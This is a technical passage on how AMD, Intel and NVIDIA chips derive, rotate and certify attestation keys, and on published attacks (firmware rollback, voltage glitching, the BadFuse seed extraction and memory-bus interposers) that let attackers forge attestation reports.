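AMD's counterpart to TDX is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD first presented in 2016. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software cannot read. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages these keys and signs attestation reports. Its firmware is stored on the same motherboard flash memory chip as the BIOS. AMD calls its first three generations of EPYC server processors Naples, Rome and Milan.

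### One key for the life of the chip

A Naples processor signs with a single key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which it derives from a secret in its fuses. The derivation uses no version number, so the chip has the same CEK under every firmware version it runs.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted the CEK from three Naples processors through a flaw in old firmware. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the chips still accepted the old firmware because it carried a valid AMD signature. An attacker could therefore reinstall the old firmware on a patched server, extract the key and claim that the server was running the latest version.

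With one stolen CEK, a cloud company could convince the hospital that an ordinary server was protected. It might do so even if it had no interest in the images, because SEV prevents hosts from saving memory by merging identical pages from different customers. A dishonest company could charge extra for SEV, leave it off and fit more customers on each server.

A thief could also pose as the destination for a virtual machine moving between servers and receive the keys to its memory. This worked even if the original server had no flaw, because the stolen CEK could belong to a different chip.

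AMD told Buhren and colleagues that a BIOS update could make the chips reject the key that had signed the old firmware. They examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no evidence that AMD had done this. Such an update would not have been enough, because a chip endorsement key (CEK) stolen earlier would still work and customers could not check whether a server had the update.

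They proposed deriving the CEK from the firmware's version numbers as well as the fuse secret, with a separate certificate for each version. AMD adopted a similar scheme for Milan.

### The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key

AMD introduced SEV-SNP, a version of SEV that also protects memory against tampering, with Milan. The chip signs reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a second fuse secret, the root seed. It uses the same one-way countdown as the toy chain of five keys, with 256 possible versions for each layer of firmware.

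*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes four layers on Milan. The first is code in read-only memory (ROM), which AMD cannot change after manufacture. The other three are the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode, each with an 8-bit SVN from 0 to 255.

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the calculation from AMD's code. Suppose a chip has bootloader version 4, SEV firmware version 20 and microcode version 210:

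1. The ROM code reads the root seed and hashes it 251 times, which is 255 minus 4.
2. It puts eight zero bytes in front of the result, hashes it once more and passes this new secret to the bootloader. It also blocks further reading of the seed.
3. The bootloader hashes the secret 235 times for the SEV firmware's version, repeats the step with the zero bytes and passes the result on.
4. The SEV firmware hashes that 45 times for the microcode's version. After one final hash, it turns the result into the signing key.

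This example leaves out five version fields that the analysed firmware sets to zero. Without the zero bytes that separate the layers, only the total number of hashes would matter, so bootloader 4 with SEV firmware 19 would give the same key as bootloader 3 with SEV firmware 20.

In the Intel design that Johnson and colleagues described, only the microcode's version goes through the one-way chain. AMD's scheme has a chain for every layer, so if the SEV firmware leaks its secrets, AMD can fix the flaw and raise only that firmware's version number.

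The chip can also derive keys for older versions. When it derives a key for an older bootloader version, it can combine that version with any number for the later layers, even 255. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues do not consider this a vulnerability, because the key still reflects the old bootloader version. But a relying party has to set a minimum for every layer, since a high number for one layer doesn't guarantee that the layers before it are up to date.

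To check a report, the relying party sends the chip's identifier and version numbers to AMD's key server, which returns a certificate for that chip at those versions. AMD has to certify keys for firmware it writes after selling the chip, so it presumably keeps a copy of each chip's root seed or an equivalent secret, with the same risk of theft as Intel's copies.

The scheme lets AMD repair flaws in deployed chips. One flaw, CVE-2024-56161, allowed a server's administrator to load malicious microcode. AMD issued new microcode and, for some platforms, new SEV firmware. After a BIOS update and a restart, a virtual machine could confirm from its attestation report that the server had the fix.

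### Why the reported version can lag

An SEV-SNP report contains several sets of version numbers, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, distinguish as follows:

| Version in the report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Current | The firmware and microcode that are running |
| Reported | The version whose key signed the report |
| Committed | The oldest version to which the platform will return |
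| Launch | The version that was running when the virtual machine started |

After a firmware update, AMD's key server may take time to make the new certificates available. Until then, the updated server can run the new firmware but sign with the previous version's key, whose signatures relying parties can already check. If the hospital required the new version from the day of its release, it could briefly reject a server that had already installed it.

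The host's software sets the reported version, but the firmware rejects any number higher than the running version. As with Intel's keys, this prevents an unpatched server from passing as patched, although a patched server can still report an older version.

This is why Asad and colleagues tell relying parties to apply their minimum to the reported version. The current version may be more up to date, but it is only a number that the firmware writes into the report, so compromised old firmware could falsify it, as it could under the fixed CEK.

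### A voltage glitch in 2021

A voltage glitch briefly disturbs a chip's power supply, causing the chip to make a mistake. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues used one to make the Secure Processor accept firmware that AMD had not signed. They did this on a Naples, a Rome and a Milan processor, using a controller that cost about $30 and a $12 flash programmer. Once they had tuned the equipment, the attack on the Milan chip took an average of 46.5 minutes to succeed.

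The researchers extracted the fixed CEK secrets from all three processors. They also extracted the secret at the top of the VCEK chain from the Milan chip and used it to derive valid keys for every possible combination of versions.

The attacker needs physical access to a chip, but it can be one he has bought, so he can forge reports without going near the victim's server. SEV-SNP allows a helper called a migration agent to move a virtual machine between servers, and the agent can obtain the key to the virtual machine's memory. With a forged report, an attacker could persuade the owner to trust a malicious agent.

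Buhren, Jacob and colleagues concluded that attestation was broken on all three generations. They write that AMD acknowledged their findings but declined to give an official statement.

AMD has since explained its position on physical attacks in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin about another flaw. AMD places attacks that need physical access outside the SEV-SNP threat model, the list of attackers the design is meant to resist, but it still released extra protection for Milan on 2 December 2025. This position is reasonable for attacks on a server in a guarded data centre, but much weaker for forged reports, because the attacker can keep the chip at home, out of reach of the data centre's guards.

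### A software-only attack in 2026

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan without touching the hardware. They used EPYC 7413 processors and assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can rewrite the firmware in flash memory. A cloud company can do both remotely, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from this kind of attacker.

Their attack combines two flaws. The first, which they call MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on the Secure Processor under an old bootloader. AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 and released a new bootloader with a higher SVN. But AMD could not correct the ROM code, and Milan does not prevent anyone from reinstalling the old bootloader, so the flaw remained exploitable.

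Shen and Qin nevertheless consider the 2021 fix cryptographically sound. An attacker who rolled back to the old bootloader could obtain only that version's keys, which relying parties could reject. Versioned keys let AMD contain a flaw that it could not remove from the chips, as long as the root seed stayed secret.

The second flaw, BadFuse, exposed the seed. The chip prevents firmware from reading the seed after start-up, but AMD had not restricted writes to the fuses that hold it. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to recover the seed by writing to these fuses. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD had not released.

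| | Voltage glitch, 2021 | Software attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | EPYC 7281 (Naples), 7272 (Rome) and 72F3 (Milan) | EPYC 7413 (Milan) |
| Access | Physical access to any one chip | Control of the host and its firmware flash |
| Outcome | CEKs for all three chips, and VCEKs of every version for the Milan chip | Root seed, and VCEKs of every version |

Someone who only wanted to forge reports could already do so by buying a Milan chip and using the glitch attack on it. With the software attack, an intruder could also take the seed from a server in use at a cloud company without entering the building.

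The result may not apply to AMD's newer processors. Shen and Qin report that Zen 4 and Zen 5, the designs after Milan's, have an extra check that blocks MilanLaunchy, but they do not show whether the fuses in those processors have the same gap.

### Why a higher version number no longer helps

Asad and colleagues point out that the attack exploited firmware flaws and did not break the key derivation. But the derivation protects new keys only from someone who does not have the seed. When AMD raises the bootloader from version 4 to version 5, the chip hashes the seed 250 times instead of 251, and an attacker who has stolen the seed can do the same. AMD's certificate for the chip at version 5 then matches the attacker's key.

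An attacker who has stolen the root seed can compute the keys for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet written. He can therefore satisfy a relying party that insists on the newest version, whereas after Foreshadow an attacker with an old SGX attestation key could not pass for a patched machine. Newer SEV-SNP reports also list which fixes are active, but he can forge that list because he signs the whole report.

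The seed still belongs to only one chip, and forged reports that use its VCEK have to carry that chip's identifier. If AMD learned of the theft, it could add the chip's existing certificates to its published list of revoked certificates and refuse to issue new ones. The hospital could also accept only chips on a list from its cloud company. This would keep out a chip that an attacker had bought elsewhere, but would not protect the hospital if the company was dishonest or an intruder had taken the seed from a listed server.

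For cloud companies that prefer not to reveal which chip signed a report, AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificates do not identify the chip. Shen and Qin explain that the server receives this key over a channel protected by its VCEK. A stolen seed therefore probably puts the VLEK at risk too, and forgeries made with the VLEK would be harder to trace.

A relying party that wants to exclude every stolen Milan seed has to reject the whole generation. It can easily recognise Milan chips because AMD has a separate root certificate for each generation. But it would also reject every honest Milan owner, and these owners could not regain its trust by installing an update, as SGX owners could after Foreshadow.

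### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then until 12 May. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which exploits a previously disclosed vulnerability. Shen and Qin reproduce the reply in an appendix.

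On 12 May, AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin about the first flaw. AMD calls it a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says the attack is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The bulletin does not mention BadFuse or the loss of the root seed.

AMD is right that the software attack depends on MilanLaunchy and that newer firmware blocks it. But an attacker who controls the flash memory can reinstall the old firmware. The 2021 fix protected relying parties because they could recognise the old version and reject it, and BadFuse removes that protection. AMD's answer therefore does not resolve the problem for SEV-SNP customers. It is also hard to reconcile with AMD's release of extra protection against a physical attack that it considered out of scope. AMD may have concluded that no update could fix BadFuse, but it did not give that reason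 in its reply.

The bulletin also covers Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors, which have the same ROM flaw but no VCEK. AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to their firmware flash where the platform allows it. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could plant malicious firmware before the buyer receives the machine, and suggest rewriting the flash with an official image.

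### Fixes for new chips and for chips already sold

Both groups of researchers proposed changes, but most of them need new silicon or new ROM code:

| Proposed fix | Proposed by | Can it reach Milan chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that detect voltage glitches | Buhren, Jacob and colleagues | No |
| ROM code that better withstands faults | Buhren, Jacob and colleagues | No |
| Removing an option to replace the AMD public key that the chip trusts | Shen and Qin | Possibly, if AMD can disable it through the fuses |
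| Including that public key in the key derivation | Shen and Qin | No |
| Write protection for the seed's fuses | Shen and Qin | Only if the chip already has it and AMD left it off |
| Mandatory error checks on the seed | Shen and Qin | Possibly, if AMD can switch them on through the fuses |

The last column is partly inference, because Shen and Qin do not test any of these fixes on deployed chips. Both groups also discuss deriving keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. This would also need new ROM code, and a chip could no longer produce keys for older versions.

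AMD may also be able to make Milan chips refuse the old bootloader. It told Buhren and colleagues in 2019 that it could do something similar on Naples, and the fuse map that Shen and Qin reconstructed for Milan includes settings for revoking public keys. If this works, an honest cloud company could protect its servers from later intruders, provided nobody had already taken the servers' seeds.

None of these updates would restore a relying party's trust in a Milan chip. A dishonest owner could extract the seed before installing the update and keep forging reports, or skip the update and forge a report showing that it was installed. The older CEK is no substitute, because it never changes and the firmware can read the secret it is derived from. A customer who needs attestation that can withstand a dishonest cloud company therefore has to move to a processor whose root secret is still safe.

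## Physical attacks that a new key does not stop, 2024–2026

An attacker who has the root seed of an AMD Milan chip can compute all its later keys. Re-keying can also fail when the root secret is safe. If the flaw is in circuitry that microcode cannot change, an attacker who still has the machine can extract the new key the same way as the old one.

Researchers published four such attacks between October 2025 and September 2026: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. The interposer records or interferes with the encrypted data travelling to and from memory. None of the attacks requires the secrets in the fuses.

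### Ermolov's encrypted fuse keys

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov claimed to have extracted two root keys from an Intel processor, which suggested that Intel's root secrets might also be compromised. In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, Lauverjat attributes the leak to microcode that failed to clear the two keys properly.

The keys that Ermolov obtained were still encrypted. The chip decrypts them with a global wrapping key built into its circuitry, and Ermolov did not have that key. According to Lauverjat, Ermolov and Intel agree on this, and the fuse keys are useless to an attacker without the wrapping key. Lauverjat's employer, Mithril Security, built a product on SGX, so it had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers. But the explanation fits Intel's 2010 patent application, which describes encrypting the fuse contents this way.

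The flaw affected only two types of processor that support SGX, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, and Intel had discontinued both. A fix can stop anyone else from copying the encrypted fuse keys, but nobody can replace the keys. Chips of the same revision share a wrapping key, and anyone who later learned it could decrypt the fuse keys already copied from those chips. Lauverjat expects Intel would then revoke the affected processors. That would be tolerable for a discontinued chip, but much less so for a server model still in wide use.

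### What server memory encryption leaves out

SGX and TDX encrypt data as it leaves the processor for memory. The encryption depends on both the key and the address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But with a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, a property called deterministic encryption (Intel, 2025).

If an enclave keeps writing one of sixteen possible values to one address, someone watching the memory connection sees at most sixteen different ciphertexts. If they can work out which value produced each ciphertext, they can read later writes to that address without the encryption key. Code that signs messages can expose its signing key this way, because the values it handles depend on that key.

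Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the assurance that the processor reads back the latest data it wrote. If an attacker replays an old ciphertext, it decrypts correctly and the processor accepts it as current.

Intel's paper explains how well the two TDX integrity modes protect memory against physical attack. Logical integrity is the default, and cryptographic integrity is an option on some processors.

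| Protection against physical attack | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data confidential | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data | No | No |

In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor stores a short check value with every 64 bytes of memory. The processor can use this value to detect altered data, but not old ciphertext replayed with its old check value. The check values also take up space otherwise used for error correction.

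SGX on personal computers had stronger protection than the server version, because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the server version as a step back that Intel took to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A cloud server needs that much memory to protect whole virtual machines.

Microcode cannot restore the stronger protection because a dedicated circuit encrypts the data on its way to memory. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how this encryption works. As Intel suggests, programs can protect particular secrets by adding fresh random data at every write, but this takes extra storage, and doing it for everything in a virtual machine would be a large task.

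### Four attacks with cheap equipment

Operators of some SGX services had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built their own for less than $1,000. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the interposers used in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

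DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory, and servers on sale today use DDR5. A passive interposer only observes memory traffic, while an active one interferes with it.

| Attack | Equipment | Platforms | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, October 2025 | Passive, DDR4, up to $1,000 | Third-generation Xeon with SGX | The attacker extracts attestation keys and can forge quotes |
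| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Active, DDR4, $50 | Third-generation Xeon with SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP | The attacker extracts SGX's provisioning key and bypasses SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Passive, DDR5, under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5 | The attacker extracts the PCK of an Intel server and can forge SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Active, DDR5, $159 in parts | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | A genuine TDX server reports a false fingerprint for the attacker's virtual machine |

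All four attacks need physical access to fit the interposer. TEE.fail and DDRop also need control of the operating system or of the software that hosts virtual machines, which a dishonest server owner already has.

The Georgia Tech and Purdue University researchers who developed WireTap told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with the extracted keys could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection. In the same article, they said that WireTap mainly attacks the confidentiality of memory, while Battering RAM mainly attacks its integrity.

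Firmware fixes can do little against Battering RAM. Its developers at KU Leuven had helped publish an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, which made two addresses point to the same memory location. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and Intel's firmware now checks for such duplicate addresses before it enables SGX or TDX. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until the start-up checks are over. It then starts redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

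### TEE.fail and the up-to-date server

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They used it to extract the PCK, the certification key behind a server's quotes, from Intel machines whose status was UpToDate. Data from one signing operation was enough to recover the key. They then used the PCK to certify attestation keys they had generated outside Intel's quoting enclave, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report.

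The quotes forged in TEE.fail verified as UpToDate, so a hospital that asked for Intel's early data and accepted no lower status would still have sent its image keys to the forger. SGAxe's forged quotes also passed verification without warnings in 2020, but Intel could then issue microcode that closed the leak, and relying parties could require it. After TEE.fail, there was no fixed version for them to require.

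Chuang and colleagues tested the stolen key on services in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to stop its operators from exploiting the transactions they see. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could trade ahead of users without detection. They also attacked dstack, software that lets developers run existing programs under TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected graphics processors with a statement from a different computer, while the work itself ran unprotected. One program they tested was a front end for a language model, so a user might have typed private questions that the machine's operator could read.

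The researchers read a private key directly from the Secret Network's own enclave and used it to get the network's master key, without using the stolen PCK. Even if Intel could protect its own enclaves from the interposer, other developers' enclaves would still be exposed.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, a feature called ciphertext hiding stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone who reads the memory bus directly. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library inside a protected virtual machine. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

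### DDRop and the genuine signature

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged TDX attestation without stealing a key. Their interposer drops selected memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDR5's design had ruled out the address trick used in Battering RAM.

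When a TDX virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX module records a fingerprint of its initial contents. The researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its fingerprint with a legitimate machine's. The module then put the false fingerprint into a valid report, and the researchers' machine passed remote attestation. The attack also worked in cryptographic integrity mode.

In the default mode, the researchers could also attack another customer's virtual machine. They switched it into a debugging mode, which worked on 50 per cent of attempts, and copied its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, so the victim's machine kept running and its attestation did not change. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

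Re-keying does not stop this forgery, because the server would sign the same false fingerprint with its new key. But the attacker needs the interposer in place when he forges the report, whereas with TEE.fail he can remove the equipment, sell the server and keep using the stolen PCK elsewhere.

### Physical access and the threat model

Intel and AMD accept the findings but do not regard them as flaws to fix. Intel says that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and does not protect against altered or replayed data. It cites its 2021 paper describing this limit, and does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on DDR5 servers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, published on the same day,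 AMD (2025) says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies also said that DDRop was out of scope because it is a physical attack.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that secure enclaves exist to resist people with physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly note that cloud companies offer these features to protect data from the companies themselves. They list technicians, people in the supply chain and law enforcement agencies as possible attackers, and say that installing the interposer takes only minutes.

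Intel published the limit years before these attacks, and a hospital that rents from a large cloud company may reasonably trust that company's physical security. But as with AMD's glitched chips, an attacker can take a PCK from his own server and use it to impersonate one in the cloud company's building. Physical security protects against this only if the relying party also knows which chips are in that building.

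Intel partly acknowledges this by advising relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. It says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the platforms' certificates. It also recommends cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 servers, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop has since shown the limits of that mode with its forged fingerprint.

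### What a new key can still do

Intel could raise the microcode's SVN even though the new microcode would not fix the memory encryption. Every updated chip would get a new PCK, and relying parties could reject the old keys. This would help only if the thief could not get the new keys too.

An attacker who owns the server can install the update and extract the new key with the interposer he already has. The new key does stop an attacker who no longer has access to the server, such as a technician who has since left or the previous owner of a second-hand processor, because he cannot compute it from the old one.

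Elod also asked in the forum post whether an owner could combine Intel's recovery procedure with a physical audit and then lock the machine away. The post had received no reply by late November 2025.

The key derivation suggests that his plan could work. The buyer would inspect the server for interposers, lock it up and then install microcode with a higher SVN. From then on, the server would sign with a key that the previous owner never had. The order matters because an interposer still in the machine could capture the new key too.

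But the buyer has to wait for Intel to issue microcode with a higher SVN, and relying parties then have to reject the old level. On a fourth-generation Xeon server, round 21 of February 2026 required only a new TDX module, which does not change the PCK. Someone who had stolen the key of a fully patched server in late 2025 could put the new module's version number into forged quotes. In June 2026, when Intel's list still ended at round 21, those quotes would have passed even against the early data. After the next microcode recovery, relying parties that use the default data would keep accepting the old key for another year.

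### Finding the chip that leaked

If Intel knows which chip's key has leaked, it can revoke that chip's certificate without waiting for a recovery. Under EPID, Intel could also revoke a single key, but only if it had a copy of the key or a signature known to be forged.

A forged quote now carries the certificate of the chip that lost its key, so anyone who recognises the forgery also knows which chip leaked. But the forgery is hard to recognise because its signature is valid, its certificate is real and its status is correct. A passive interposer does not alter the server's data, so the theft of the key may not appear in the server's own records.

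A thief might be caught if he used one certificate for a thousand supposed servers, or for a server that the cloud company says it does not own. Intel's old service received all the EPID quotes, but relying parties now check quotes themselves. A hospital and a bank that had each received a quote signed with the same stolen key would therefore have to compare records to notice. If the thief deceived only one customer, there may be no other records to compare.

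Revocation is also only a small setback for a dishonest owner, because he can buy another server and start again. He could also update the same server and extract its next key, so Intel would have to withhold certificates for the chip's later TCB levels too, since each certificate covers only one level. But an honest buyer of a second-hand server needs Intel to certify the new key once he has secured the machine and installed the update. Intel cannot tell from the chip's keys which kind of owner has the server, so it would need some evidence of who has it and how they protect it.

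### Approved machines and new hardware

Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are starting to check that servers are in secure cloud data centres and to list individual processors in known locations. A processor not on the list gets no secrets, even if its quote is UpToDate. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse machines.

These measures would stop someone who buys a server to extract its key, as long as that server is not on the approved list. They would not stop a technician who fits an interposer to an approved server, or a cloud company that attacks its own machines. They also require the customer to trust the operator, which SGX was supposed to make unnecessary. They would do the most harm to networks that anyone can join, because an approved list excludes the small operators those networks were set up to admit.

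A lasting fix needs a new memory encryption circuit. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic as of 2026, and says Intel discontinued the stronger form of memory encryption on personal computers partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that changes with every write and still works for large memories.

AMD has announced a different kind of physical protection for its Versal chips, which are used in defence and industrial equipment. A second piece of silicon covers the back of the chip, monitors it for tampering and prevents it from starting if someone removes the cover. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027. The cover protects the chip itself, but an interposer attack targets the connection between the processor and its memory.

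*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting that connection by authenticating the memory modules. The manufacturer would put a private key in each module, and the processor would check the module's certificate before setting up a protected channel to it. The processor would then clear the memory so that nobody could reuse earlier data. Existing servers would need new processors and new memory to adopt this. The processor would also have to check each module against lists of revoked modules, because an attacker who extracted a module's key could build an interposer that poses as that module.

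## How AI accelerators attest and change keys today

NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) are widely used to train and run AI models. NVIDIA's Hopper generation introduced the first commercial confidential computing for GPUs, the kind of protection that SGX, TDX and SEV provide on ordinary processors. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper.

A Hopper GPU derives a new attestation key when its firmware changes, much as an Intel server gets a new PCK when its CPUSVN rises. But a second key, which NVIDIA burned into the GPU at the factory, certifies the attestation key and apparently never changes. If that second key leaks, NVIDIA can revoke the GPU but cannot re-key it.

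NVIDIA publishes only part of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the rest from patents, the open-source parts of the driver and experiments on Hopper-generation H100 GPUs.

### One GPU attestation, step by step

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone, so it works with a virtual machine that TDX or SEV-SNP protects. Intel describes trust in the GPU as depending on trust in the CPU. Suppose the hospital's image service now runs an AI model on an H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine. The hospital first checks the virtual machine's quote, and then a verification program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU. The steps are based on Gu and colleagues, with some details from NVIDIA's guides.

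1. As the GPU starts, code that NVIDIA cannot change after manufacture loads the first piece of updatable firmware and authenticates it. The GPU mixes a secret from its fuses with measurements (hashes) of firmware to derive its attestation key.
2. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation key with its Device Identity Key, the key from the factory.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate, and the driver supplies the other three: the provisioner's, the model's and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
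4. The verifier checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. This uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and the possible answers in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* are "good", "revoked" and "unknown".
5. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The GPU returns a report with that number, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It signs the report with the attestation key.
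6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate.
7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for that driver and that VBIOS. These signed files list the expected measurements, and they have certificates of their own that NVIDIA can revoke. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with the lists.
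8. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state, and the virtual machine can start sending it work.

The "driver" measurements cover only part of the driver. A user reported in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* that the check still passed after they loaded a modified driver module. A reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver program that runs in the virtual machine. That program handles the keys for the connection to the GPU, so the hospital has to verify it through the processor's attestation. A forged TDX quote therefore also undermines the GPU check, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

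On Blackwell servers, several GPUs can work for one customer through a shared switch. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this on an eight-GPU B300 server. They found that the customer can verify the TDX evidence and the state of the GPUs, but cannot yet get evidence about the switch's routing tables or the host software that sets them. If NVIDIA fixed a flaw in that software, attestation would not show the customer whether the operator had installed the fix.

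### The identity key

Gu and colleagues call the Device Identity Key unique and immutable. NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into Blackwell at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. It calls this key the foundation of the attestation chain.

Neither description explicitly rules out a firmware update replacing the identity key, but NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* strongly suggests that it doesn't. The guide advises anyone whose GPU certificate chain fails the revocation check to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. If a firmware update could give the GPU a new identity, NVIDIA would presumably recommend that first.

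One advantage over Intel's arrangement is that a GPU certifies its own new attestation key, so the operator does not have to wait for a certificate. After an SGX recovery, Intel has to certify every chip's new PCK from its stored secrets. NVIDIA also does not need to keep a copy of the GPU's private keys, although it does not say in its documents whether it keeps one.

The disadvantage is that NVIDIA cannot stop a GPU from certifying a key for old firmware, whereas Intel can refuse to certify an outdated level. The GPU signs whatever attestation key it has derived, so the verifier has to detect that the firmware is old.

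Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well the GPU protects the identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2, a small security processor inside the GPU, can access it. NVIDIA's patents assign attestation to SEC2, but an NVIDIA conference talk assigned it to a different security processor. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it matters more for recovery. If only fixed circuitry or ROM code can use the identity key, as NVIDIA's description of Blackwell implies, a flaw in updatable firmware should not expose it. However, researchers got past a similar barrier around the root seed in AMD's Milan.

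### Version-bound and measurement-bound keys

Intel's PCK and AMD's VCEK are bound to version numbers, because the chip derives each key from a secret and those numbers. An NVIDIA GPU instead derives its attestation key from a secret and a hash of the firmware, which binds the key to the firmware's measurement.

Suppose a maker issues three firmware releases. Release A has SVN 2. Release B adds a function without fixing a security flaw, so it keeps SVN 2. Release C fixes a security flaw, so its SVN rises to 3.

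| Release | SVN | Version-bound key | Measurement-bound key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | K2 | Key for A's hash |
| B | 2 | K2 | Key for B's hash |
| C | 3 | K3 | Key for C's hash |

If someone reinstalls release A after C, neither kind of chip can produce C's key while A is running, provided that the firmware cannot read the underlying secret. Neither kind of key prevents the rollback itself. With version numbers, the hospital can reject A with one rule, "SVN 3 or higher", which will also accept future releases. The hospital cannot tell from a hash which release is newer, so it needs a list of acceptable hashes, and somebody has to add every new release and remove every bad one.

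The two kinds of key differ most in access to older data. A chip at SVN 3 can hash K3 to get K2 and open files from before the update. A chip cannot derive A's key from C's hash, so the owner has to move the data before updating or lose it. SGX enclaves have the same problem when their developers bind sealing keys to an enclave's exact contents.

A GPU may not need access to older data. Gu and colleagues do not describe the H100 sealing any files for later use. The virtual machine keeps the data and sends it to the GPU over an encrypted connection, and the GPU wipes its protected memory and deletes the connection keys when it resets. If an accelerator stored encrypted model weights through a power cut, a storage key bound only to the firmware measurement would be a poor choice, because every firmware update would lock the owner out of the weights.

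Measurement-bound keys are better when several releases share an SVN. An attacker who steals K2 from a chip running A can also sign as a chip running B. Measurement-bound keys would prevent this because A and B have different keys. The hospital could also reject B alone if B's new function turned out to have a flaw, without waiting for the maker to raise the SVN. Measurement-bound keys also let the maker issue any number of releases, while a chain of version keys has a fixed length.

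These benefits require more bookkeeping. NVIDIA's manifest service has identifiers for individual driver and VBIOS releases, such as driver 535.104.05, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. A working GPU can also fail attestation because its measurements don't match the listed ones. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off a memory channel through the fuses, which alters the measurements and caused attestation failures with a range of drivers up to version 550.90.12. NVIDIA said the failures were not a security vulnerability, but a strict relying party would have rejected those GPUs. The repair also means that NVIDIA can still write some fuses after a GPU has been in use, though there is no sign that it can rewrite the identity key this way.

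A maker could combine the two methods by deriving a storage key from the SVN and an attestation key from the measurement. Stored data would then remain readable after an update, and each release would still have its own attestation key.

### What a thief could do with each key

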